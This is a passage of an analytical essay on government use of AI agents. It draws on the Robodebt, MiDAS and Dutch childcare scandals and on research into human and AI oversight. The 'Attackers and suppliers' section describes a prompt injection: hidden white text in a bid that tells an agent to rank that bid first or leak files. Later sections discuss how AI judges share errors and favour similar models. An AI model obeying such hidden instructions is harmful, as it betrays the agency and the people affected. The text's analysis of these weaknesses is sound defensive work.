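No outcome data yet show whether the FCA's agents work. Neither its statements nor the lawyers' accounts of them report how much sooner an agent detected a problem, how much harm it prevented or how many cases it missed. But the first responder would be fairly easy to test. The FCA could randomly assign half of the 9,000 firms to the agent and leave the rest under its current methods. After a year, supervisors who did not know which firms had been assigned to the agent could inspect a sample from each half. The FCA would then know whether the agent had missed more abuse than the current methods, and whether anyone had acted sooner on what it found.

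### Supervising users and testing models

Even an excellent result in that trial would be very little evidence about how to govern the companies that develop AI, as opposed to those that use it. The FCA does not license AI models. In guidance issued in November 2026, it left responsibility with the regulated firm even when an outside supplier built the AI system, and noted that Parliament decides which technology providers need authorisation, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Rathi told MPs on 13 October that the FCA was not yet asking for new powers over AI.

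The release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model worried British officials, and the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury urgently contacted the largest financial firms about cyber risks, according to Slaughter and May. They could help the firms prepare, but an FCA agent that read every report from those firms would not have learned how Anthropic had trained the model or whether it should have released it.

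Other public bodies test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has already automated much of the work of running its tests. In 2024 it released Inspect, free software that gives an AI model a series of tasks, records what it does and scores the results. Another AI model can do some of the scoring. This saves much repetitive work, but people still have to choose the tests, check for cheating and judge what the results mean. METR's November results suggest that AI is still poor at this kind of work.

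Faster testing also helps some of these bodies more than others. AISI can't legally stop a release, so a quicker test gives a developer earlier advice, which the developer may ignore. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began testing models before release under voluntary agreements signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The AI Act gives the EU AI Office much stronger powers. The office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and the European Commission can fine developers that break the rules. AI agents could help the office's staff read those documents and run more tests, but the office relies on the Act for access to the documents and models.

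## What happened when governments let software decide

British regulators' AI agents are too new for anyone to know how much harm they might do. But governments began letting simpler software issue fraud accusations and demands for money more than a decade ago, and courts and official inquiries have since examined what went wrong. Cases from Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands are the best evidence so far on the fourth step of the argument, that the downsides of agent-like capabilities are bearable.

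### Robodebt in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used software to search for welfare recipients it had overpaid. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, but tax records showed only their annual earnings. If a recipient did not supply payslips or other evidence, the software divided her annual earnings evenly across the fortnights and used the result to calculate a debt.

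Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December and then loses her job. From January to June she earns nothing, reports this truthfully and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. Under the rules of this invented benefit, she would lose 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$200 a fortnight. The software reasons as follows:

1. She earned 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000 in the year.
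2. Divided over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight.
3. Someone who earns A$1,000 should lose half of A$800, so she should have received only A$200 a fortnight.
4. The government therefore overpaid her by A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, and she owes A$5,200.

In fact she owes nothing. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it suits students particularly badly because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

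Recipients had to prove they did not owe the money, and the letters lacked reasons or a contact number, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Some people appealed and won. A tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the government kept using it on everyone else.

The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and a minister put the number of victims at 433,000. One mother lost A$11,500 from her bank account overnight even though she had agreed to a payment plan. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept relying on averaged income alone until November 2019. It settled a class action and cancelled the debts in 2020.

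The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated who was to blame. It called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", according to the Goulburn Post, and rejected as untrue part of the evidence about income averaging from Scott Morrison, a former minister and later prime minister. Australia's anti-corruption commission later found that two senior officials had acted corruptly but Morrison had not. One official had misled another department while preparing the original proposal for cabinet, and the other had misled the ombudsman. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the anti-corruption commission referred neither official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

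### MiDAS in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software decide whether people had committed fraud, a more serious accusation than Robodebt's. The software, MiDAS, compared unemployment claims with employers' wage records. If an employer reported only a quarterly total, MiDAS spread it evenly over 13 weeks, which was Robodebt's mistake on a smaller scale.

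According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it concluded that she had lied on purpose. Answering could also lead to a finding of fraud. One question asked why she had thought she was entitled to benefits, and if she chose "I needed the money", MiDAS found fraud even if she had denied giving false information. For overpayments of $500 or more, the penalty was four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, who sued, received a demand for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380.

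Many people didn't know they had been accused of fraud. MiDAS could search six years of claims, so its notices often went to people who had stopped receiving benefits and no longer checked their online accounts. Its emails did not mention fraud, and letters kept going to addresses from which earlier mail had been returned. If people didn't appeal within 30 days, the agency could seize their tax refunds and wages. Grant Bauserman protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015 and didn't withdraw its accusation until that September, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022).

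The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, involving 49,910 people. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the findings that software had made alone and 44% of those that also involved an investigator. In most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS had no means of judging whether an overpayment was fraud.

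The lower figure for investigators is some evidence that people caught errors, though the agency may have sent them different kinds of case. That figure is still alarmingly high. Staff could decide cases by following the same decision trees as the software, so even careful staff would get bad results when the rules were bad.

The agency had trouble counting its automated decisions. Its 2017 review attributed 40,195 findings, or 64%, to the computer program. In an earlier lawsuit, it had estimated that only about 14.8% of all findings might have resulted from what the plaintiffs called "auto-adjudication". The figures probably rest on different definitions, but a claimant could not have relied on either to learn whether a person had considered her case.

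Correcting the errors took more than eight years. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and two years later it was refunding $20.8 million. A separate $20 million settlement won final approval only in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people share it, or roughly $6,700 each before legal costs (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had moved the agency's director to "special projects".

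### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Dutch law caused much more of the harm in the third case. Parents received an allowance for childcare and had to pay part of the cost themselves. If they paid too little or made a mistake in their paperwork, the tax office could demand the whole allowance back. A mother who had received €9,000 and failed to pay €300 of her share might have to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

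From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a risk model to help decide whom to investigate. The model treated foreign nationality as a warning sign, and officials who checked the cases it selected could not see why it had selected them, Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Parents lost their childcare allowances without being told why, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020).

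The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2004 and 2019. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (DutchNews, 2024) reported that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, though it is hard to know how many would have stayed at home if their parents had not been accused.

The government started compensating parents in 2020, and this went wrong too. It expected several thousand victims but eventually paid 44,000 people. At least 20,000 of them were not victims, according to sources and internal documents described in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 or more each, they would have received at least €600 million. The tax office's records of the warning letters it had sent could have helped identify these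 parents, but politicians stopped officials from using them. The ministry said it had widely assumed the records were incomplete, and that it could not say how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one. A later parliamentary inquiry blamed the cabinet, parliament, government agencies and the courts (House of Representatives, *Blind voor mens en recht*, 2024). That is probably accurate, but with blame spread so widely, few individuals had to answer for what they did.

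### How much of this was the software's fault

Without the software, Dutch officials working from paper files would still have demanded full repayment for small mistakes. The risk model helped determine who suffered, but parliament passed the law and failed to correct it. The inquiry also blamed budget cuts, which worsened the service parents received and gave agencies a reason to look for enough fraud to cover the cost of the search.

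Without software, Robodebt would have been much smaller. Staff had sometimes averaged income before 2015, but they usually looked for other evidence first. Automation raised the number of reviews from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week at the peak. The software worked as the government had designed it to, but the government had no legal basis for treating the results as debts. It kept the scheme running for three years after the problem became public.

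Staff could have warned their superiors sooner. The Royal Commission recommended that the welfare agency consult frontline staff when it designs new programmes and give them better ways to report problems. It also wanted officials to finish draft legal advice within three months or record why they hadn't. Otherwise a department can avoid unwelcome advice by never asking for the final version.

Michigan's MiDAS is the clearest failure of software design, because it decided whether claimants had intended fraud, which it could not assess. But the design had a purpose, as one contractor recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture where staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". Staff considered such findings too harsh on claimants, and the later reversals of fraud findings suggest they were right to hesitate. The agency also collected the penalties, and its penalty and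 interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

A lawyer for claimants told the Metro Times that staff still followed many of the same abusive standards after the automation was turned off. In the year to September 2016, administrative judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions that reached them. People are more likely to appeal bad decisions than good ones, so the agency's overall error rate was probably lower.

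### What carries over to AI agents

All three systems predate today's AI agents, which would probably avoid some of their mistakes. An agent could read payslips, notice that someone had worked for only half the year, and ask her about the missing months. It could also understand a claimant who explained in her own words that she had misread the form.

AI agents that read better would not fix the incentives or the legal rules. An agency could still tell an agent to treat silence as guilt, demand money before hearing an appeal, or meet a savings target. A more persuasive agent might even make things worse, because a well-written letter citing a person's own bank records would convince more people to pay debts they don't owe.

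Correction could become harder as well. MiDAS applied fixed rules, so reviewers could identify everyone it had accused because they didn't reply and overturn those findings together. An AI agent may treat two similar cases differently for reasons nobody can reconstruct. A government might then have to reopen every file, a task the Dutch ministry has not completed.

The cases are less informative about regulating AI companies. A large developer has lawyers and can challenge a mistaken order within days, while many people on benefits could not find out what they were accused of. An agent that only suggests which company to inspect also has no power to take anyone's wages. But the cases are strong evidence against letting agents impose penalties on ordinary people or small firms before anyone has heard their side.

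### What newer systems may decide

In September 2025, Albania gave a minister's title to Diella, an AI system that had started that January as a virtual assistant on the government's website. Prime Minister Edi Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption. But the decree appointing the new cabinet made Rama responsible for the virtual minister, so Diella has much less legal authority than its title suggests.

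Incorruptible software also doesn't prevent corruption by the people who instruct it. If an official writes a tender that only his friend's company can satisfy, the software will choose that company even if it applies the criteria correctly. In December 2025 a court put the head of the agency that developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected tender-rigging.

Most other governments have given their systems less ambitious tasks. The Inter-American Development Bank's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026) describes Estonia's Bürokratt, which connects AI assistants across more than 18 public organisations, and an American service that lets AI agents search official federal documents directly. The US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff optional AI agents in December 2025. The following month, Medicare began a more consequential trial in six states. Technology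 companies in the trial use AI to help judge whether certain treatments are necessary.

| System | What it does | Who has the final say | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania's Diella | Helps people obtain documents and is meant to assess tenders | The prime minister is responsible for it | Counts of documents issued, but no known evaluation of tenders |
| Estonia's Bürokratt | Helps people find the right public service | The organisations that provide the services | Number of organisations connected |
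| US Government Publishing Office's service | Lets AI agents read official documents | It makes no decisions about people | Running since January 2026 |
| FDA's agents | Help with meetings, product reviews and inspections | FDA staff | Figures on staff use rather than accuracy |
| Medicare's trial | Helps to assess requests for treatment | A clinician must review refusals | The trial runs until the end of 2031 |
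| US Department of Transportation's drafting tool | Drafts regulations | Officials, usually after public comment | No known measure of quality |
| UAE's Regulatory Intelligence Office | Helps draft laws and suggests changes | The cabinet | A forecast of up to 70% faster lawmaking |

The Medicare trial deserves the closest attention because the companies receive a share of the money they save. Medicare adjusts their payments for quality and requires a clinician to review each refusal. But Michigan also had people involved in many cases and still reversed 44% of the findings in those cases. A useful evaluation would measure both the savings and the number of patients refused a treatment they later turned out to need.

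ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation was using Google's Gemini to draft regulations. Officials wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days. This could save months of writing. But if officials also let AI answer the public's comments on a draft without reading the comments themselves, the comment process no longer serves its purpose.

The United Arab Emirates announced its regulatory office in April 2025. Its 70% figure is a forecast, not a measured result. The country's national council only advises on laws, so even a real saving there would be weak evidence of how much AI could speed up a legislature that has to win votes.

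Software has had real successes, mostly in narrower work. The US Treasury said that machine learning helped it recover $1 billion lost to cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year. The software looked for suspicious payments and did not have to judge whether a poor person had meant to lie. But the Treasury's figure leaves out how many legitimate payments the software delayed, and Michigan's growing penalty fund shows that money collected is a poor measure of accuracy.

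### Rights to notice, reasons and appeal

The legal scholar Danielle Citron identified many of these problems in *Technological Due Process* (2008), five years before MiDAS started. Due process requires a government to tell people what it plans to do to them, give its reasons and let them respond before an impartial person. Citron argued that software can defeat all these protections at once. A notice that can't explain the decision is of little use, as is a hearing before an official who trusts the computer.

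Citron also worried that programmers can change policy without public debate when they turn law into code. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into a benefits system. Citron proposed that agencies test their systems, publish the code, record the rules behind each decision and require officials to explain how much they relied on the software. She also wanted people to make the decisions that need discretion. MiDAS would have failed this last test, because judging intent requires discretion.

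Citron also explained why ordinary appeals do not correct mass errors. American courts weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against what it would add in a case like the one before them. An expert examination of some software might cost $50,000, which looks far too expensive when a claimant stands to lose $2,000, even though it could prevent $20 million in wrongful charges if the same error affects 10,000 people. The tribunal decisions on Robodebt had a similar weakness, because each helped one person and the tribunal didn't publish them. The Royal Commission recommended publishing important decisions of this kind.

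It also recommended that the government tell people in plain language when it automates decisions, give them a clear way to seek review, and release its rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. A separate body would audit the systems. These checks matter because most people can't tell from the one letter they receive that a formula is wrong for everyone.

Europeans have a more specific right under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which generally protects people from decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. But national law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, so governments can create exceptions for themselves.

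The word "solely" creates a larger gap, because an agency might escape the rule by having an official approve each decision, even if she accepts nearly all of them. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But in Michigan, about 10,000 of the findings that the agency reversed had involved an investigator, so a right that covered only fully automated decisions might still not have helped the people affected.

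Compensation after the harm is also uncertain. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could sue the state for damages if it took their property without due process and no other adequate remedy existed. This gives a government a financial reason to test its software. But individual officials are harder to hold liable. Sutton (2023) ruled for two agency supervisors in the federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, because the remaining claimants hadn't shown that the procedures violated "clearly established law". A test like this favours officials who try something new, because courts have had less time to establish what the law requires, and AI agents will be new for some years.

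### Attackers and suppliers

AI agents add a danger that MiDAS did not have, because outsiders can give them instructions. Suppose a government uses an AI agent to compare bids for a bridge, and one company's bid includes an instruction to rank it first, written in white text on a white page. A human reader would not see the instruction, but the agent might follow it. Hidden instructions could also make an agent send confidential files to a stranger.

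Jason Truppi, a former FBI agent who founded a software company, argues in FedScoop's *Agentic AI is coming to government faster than its guardrails* that each new permission given to an AI agent gives an attacker another opportunity. Permissions can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that can both read tax records and send emails can leak the records, while an agent with only one of those permissions can't. Ten permissions make 45 possible pairs to check, and 20 make 190. Truppi adds that most agencies cannot consistently reconstruct what data an AI system used or which permissions it relied on.

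Agencies can limit what an instruction hidden in a bid can do by splitting the work between two agents. One could read the bids and pass on only a completed form for each, while the second compares the forms without seeing the original documents. A false statement on a form could still mislead the second agent, and this is less convenient than using a single all-purpose agent.

Dependence on a supplier is another problem. An agency that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work can't easily cope if its AI model becomes too expensive or unavailable. Any office relying on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 would have had to manage without it for 18 days. Politics can also interrupt supply. In February 2026 the US defence secretary declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", so the Pentagon and its contractors could no longer use its models without legal danger, Fukuyama wrote in Persuasion.

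Fukuyama also warns that companies can gain influence over a government that outsources its expertise to them. An AI regulator that relies on a developer's model to read evidence and draft decisions may hesitate to suspend that model when it should.

A second supplier would help if the agency regularly tested whether it could switch. Running a downloadable model on the government's own computers would also help, because no company could turn it off remotely. But the government would then need staff to run, secure and update the model, and many public bodies started buying AI services because they lacked such staff.

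## Experiments and surveys on oversight and acceptance

Most proposals for AI agents in government rely on a person to catch the agents' mistakes, as Mills' approver is meant to. Michigan's investigators let many wrong fraud findings through, but they worked under bad rules, so their record doesn't show how well a person would check a machine under good ones. Experiments come closer to measuring that.

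### How people treat a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Some people have the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, and ignore good advice because it came from a machine. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes that both tendencies make decisions worse. An agency that tells its staff to be more sceptical of software may therefore reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion.

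Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in the Netherlands. They showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. In two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert, so the study found no sign that they deferred to machines in particular.

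The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance, from either the algorithm or the expert, more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They did not find it in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, and suggest that the recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, officials can learn to resist the bias, though they may become less alert to it as people forget the scandal.

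In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a realistic mock system for predicting crime, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional intuition. Adding an explanation to a recommendation did not change how much they trusted it.

An approver like these officers would catch surprising mistakes and miss those that fit what she already believed. In a hypothetical agency, an AI system makes ten mistakes in a week, and its supervisors catch 80% of the mistakes that surprise them but only 20% of those that fit their beliefs. If half the mistakes are surprising, the supervisors catch five. But if the agency trained the system on its own past decisions, most of the mistakes may fit the supervisors' beliefs. If nine of the ten do, the supervisors would catch only two or three.

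The teachers in these experiments were imaginary, so nobody's job was at stake. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also gave participants the contradictory evidence, which officials usually have to look for themselves. Earlier research described in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely more on software, and that having to answer to others reduces automation bias. A simple experiment without a deadline could therefore make officials look more careful than they are at work, while a lack of accountability could have the opposite effect.

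### The case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, of which 23 were laws or proposed laws. He found three approaches and thinks that none of them works:

- **Restricting decisions that software makes alone.** These rules have the same loophole as the EU's ban on "solely" automated decisions.
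- **Letting officials overrule the software.** People often overrule good recommendations and accept bad ones. American judges, for example, have frequently rejected software's advice to release defendants before trial, and some have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.
- **Requiring "meaningful" oversight.** This usually means that officials must be able to overrule the software, understand it and consider other information. But automation bias can persist even after training and explicit instructions to check the software's work.

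Explanations may not help officials understand the software well enough to correct it. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and another in which transparency made them worse at detecting errors. This is especially concerning with language models, which can produce a fluent explanation for almost any recommendation.

Green's deeper objection is that human oversight makes people comfortable with software they should reject. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk, at sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a tool if it may inform only decisions that judges would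 have reached anyway.

Oversight can also shift blame to the wrong person. An agency's leaders choose the software and set its targets, but the official who approved a bad recommendation is held responsible for it. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of the algorithm it used to decide what help to offer job seekers. When people criticised the algorithm, the service called it only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

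Green wants a government agency to explain in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it effectively. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval.

One reply is that people sometimes catch errors. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff used a risk score to help decide which families to investigate and overrode many of the scores that were wrong. So his evidence supports the claim that people are unreliable overseers much better than the claim that they can't oversee software at all.

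Another reply is that an official can be useful even if she doesn't make decisions more accurate on average. She can hear an objection that the forms have no space for, and give reasons to someone who wants to appeal. Green could accept this and still say that an agency should not treat the official's approval as proof that the software is safe.

Mills's own remedy, public approval of a whole system, also has a weakness, because approval takes time and suppliers replace their models often. He counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025, when he started his review, and July 2026. If every replacement needed public approval, an agency would either work with old models or spend much of its time seeking permission. But approving a whole system doesn't slow individual decisions, so a regulator that wants to act quickly would be better served by it than by a rule that a person must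 approve each action.

An agency could also measure how well its approvers catch mistakes. For example, if it planted 50 drafts with known mistakes among 1,000 real ones and the approvers caught 30, the detection rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Unlike a laboratory experiment, the trial would test real officials at their normal pace. It would not measure how well they catch kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

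### When there is too much to review

Even a good reviewer needs time to check each proposal. Suppose a hypothetical agency's AI agents propose 500 actions a day and each takes 15 minutes to check. The agency needs 125 hours of review a day, or 18 reviewers if each can review for seven hours. With five reviewers, it has 35 hours, enough to check 140 proposals properly. It can leave the other 360 waiting, let them through unchecked, or spend about four minutes on each of the 500.

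Software companies already have this problem. Programmers usually submit code changes as "pull requests", which a colleague checks before the company adopts them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, and they had roughly done so by the tenth month.

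The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The other human reviews were approvals without comment.

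Because the total grew so much, percentages hide part of the change. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as much code as before, but the amount nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. An agency could similarly report that its officials were checking more decisions by its agents than ever, while far more went unchecked.

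He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed roughly flat, and developers did not follow AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than with new features. This is some evidence that the company could reduce human review without much harm to quality. But reversals are a crude measure that misses undetected defects and code that has become harder to maintain. The company was unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on its developers' use of the tools, and developers chose when to start using them. Results from this one company can't show what would happen in a government office.

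A regulator would probably find its mistakes later than a software company does. Bad code often crashes or fails an automatic test. If an agent wrongly decides that a firm needs no investigation, the mistake may have no visible effect for years, and the person who approved the decision may never learn that it was wrong.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often people reviewed code in open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI software. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused most of it. People reviewed a far smaller share of pull requests from contributors classed as "fleet operators",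 at times less than 30%.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people produced with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. An agency would instead want to check most closely the work it has the least reason to trust.

When people do review AI-written code, they may take longer. He and colleagues found that AI-written code took about 20% longer to go from first human review to adoption than other code of similar size, though it did not go through more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a larger study of 278,790 review conversations, found 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. Either result would make an estimate based on human work too low. If each review took 18 minutes instead of 15, the agency in the example would need 150 hours a day.

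A regulator can keep human approval meaningful by limiting how many proposals its agents make. With five reviewers, the limit in the example would be 140 a day. But the agency could act no faster than five people can review proposals, so it would lose most of the speed it wanted from agents. He and his colleagues suggest deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human approval and monitoring what people no longer review. This is more realistic, though it means giving up the claim that a person approves everything.

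### AI systems that check AI systems

The obvious alternative is to let AI do more of the checking, as developers have already started to do. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. The results did not support the claim that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing so much AI-written code. Interviews suggested that teams often adopt AI review because they already have too much to check, so finding heavy workloads on teams that use AI review doesn't show that it caused them.

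Such checks depend on the systems making different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how far they do. They started from a measure of how often two models are right or wrong on the same questions, beyond what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two unrelated models are each right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so chance alone produces 82% agreement. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

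They then had nine models grade 39 models' written answers to hard exam questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. One Qwen grader marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had been right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

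Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, AI models will become less independent as checkers of other models while people rely on them more for that work. But the study measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and the models it tested are now old. It also could not show that similarity caused the graders' favouritism.

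Newer work points the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. That sounds low, but it made the ten judges worth only about 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same answer:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Adding more judges hardly helps. If the average correlation stayed at 0.21, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

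Paying for better models may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI system built to grade work. The two kinds made correlated errors, even when the language models were among their suppliers' more expensive ones.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the paper measures an error as the gap between a forecast and what happened. When something unlikely happens, even good forecasters who have never spoken to each other will all be wrong in the same direction. A regulator should worry more about errors that a careful person could have avoided.

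These correlations give a rough idea of how much a regulator would gain by avoiding the models that its firms use. In an invented case, a bank's AI system misses 10% of suspicious payments, and so does the regulator's. The number that both miss depends on how closely their errors match:

| Relationship between the systems | Missed by both, out of 10,000 suspicious payments |
|---|---:|
| Unrelated errors | 100 |
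| Errors with a correlation of 0.21 | About 290 |
| Exactly the same errors | 1,000 |

The middle row uses Hossain and colleagues' average, which comes from grading tasks, so the figure for payments could be quite different. The table suggests that a regulator gains a lot by choosing a different supplier, but less than it would if the two systems' errors were independent. The graders' favouritism could also be a problem. If a firm's AI writes its compliance report, a similar model at the regulator might judge the report too leniently, though these studies did not test that.

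Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes the judges share. A financial regulator could use cases that investigators have already settled. People would have to keep producing new examples, since a set based only on old fraud would not show whether the systems had missed a new kind.

### What people say they would accept

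Oversight that catches errors could still leave a regulator with powers the public does not want it to have. Surveys can help show whether people accept those powers, but the results depend heavily on what people think they are agreeing to.

For Mills' review, Yonder Consulting asked 5,026 British consumers in April 2026 whether they would use several possible AI services for their own money. About 36% said they would use AI that only assists them, 30% would use AI that acts with their permission, and 20% would use AI that acts on its own within goals they had set. Mills' summary emphasises that one in five people are open to AI making decisions for them, but fewer than half said they would use even the AI that only assists.

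Respondents cared more about protection than convenience. When asked what would make them more willing to use AI, 32% chose clear protections if something went wrong, 30% chose evidence that the AI was accurate, and 24% said nothing would persuade them. About two thirds worried about their data being misused, and a similar share worried about having no protection.

Consumers were more likely to use AI for complicated, high-stakes matters such as investments and debt than for paying bills. But in eight focus groups that the FCA ran in London and Leeds, participants trusted AI less when money or personal data was at risk. One said, "at the end of the day, it's my decision". These findings are compatible, because people may want AI to explain a pension but not choose one for them.

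A customer's willingness to delegate her savings to a financial assistant does not give an automated regulator authority over other people. She chooses the assistant, sets its limits and can turn it off, and its mistakes mostly cost her own money. An FCA agent that flagged a small broker for investigation would be using public authority over someone who never agreed to it and can't turn it off.

The survey doesn't show that people would reject an automated regulator either. Someone who would never give AI access to her bank account might welcome the FCA using it against fraudsters.

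People may object to public decisions made by algorithms. Green cites studies in which people considered algorithms' decisions less fair and trustworthy than people's, and found it dehumanising for an algorithm to evaluate them. Some people have protested with signs such as "Families over Algorithms". But these objections concern decisions about individuals. People might feel differently about an agent that suspended a large company's AI model, since the suspension might protect the public.

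A survey experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would describe an official decision to several thousand people and randomly vary three details: whether an official must approve it, whether anyone can appeal, and whether it affects a family's benefits or a company's product. The differences in acceptance would show how much each detail matters to people, but not whether the approval or the appeal works.

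That is a serious limitation, because people often assume protections that don't exist. Only 40% of the consumers in Mills' survey knew they would have no formal route to compensation after bad financial advice from a general-purpose AI service. Many focus group participants thought safeguards were already in place. Similarly, someone who accepts an AI regulator because "a person approves every decision" may imagine an official who reads the whole file, and might answer differently if the question said the official had four minutes to review it.

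An automated regulator needs more than well-informed support to be legitimate. It needs legal authority, and the people it affects need a fair chance to challenge it. The Robodebt scheme had no legal basis for its debts, and a survey showing that most Australians approved of it would not have made them lawful.
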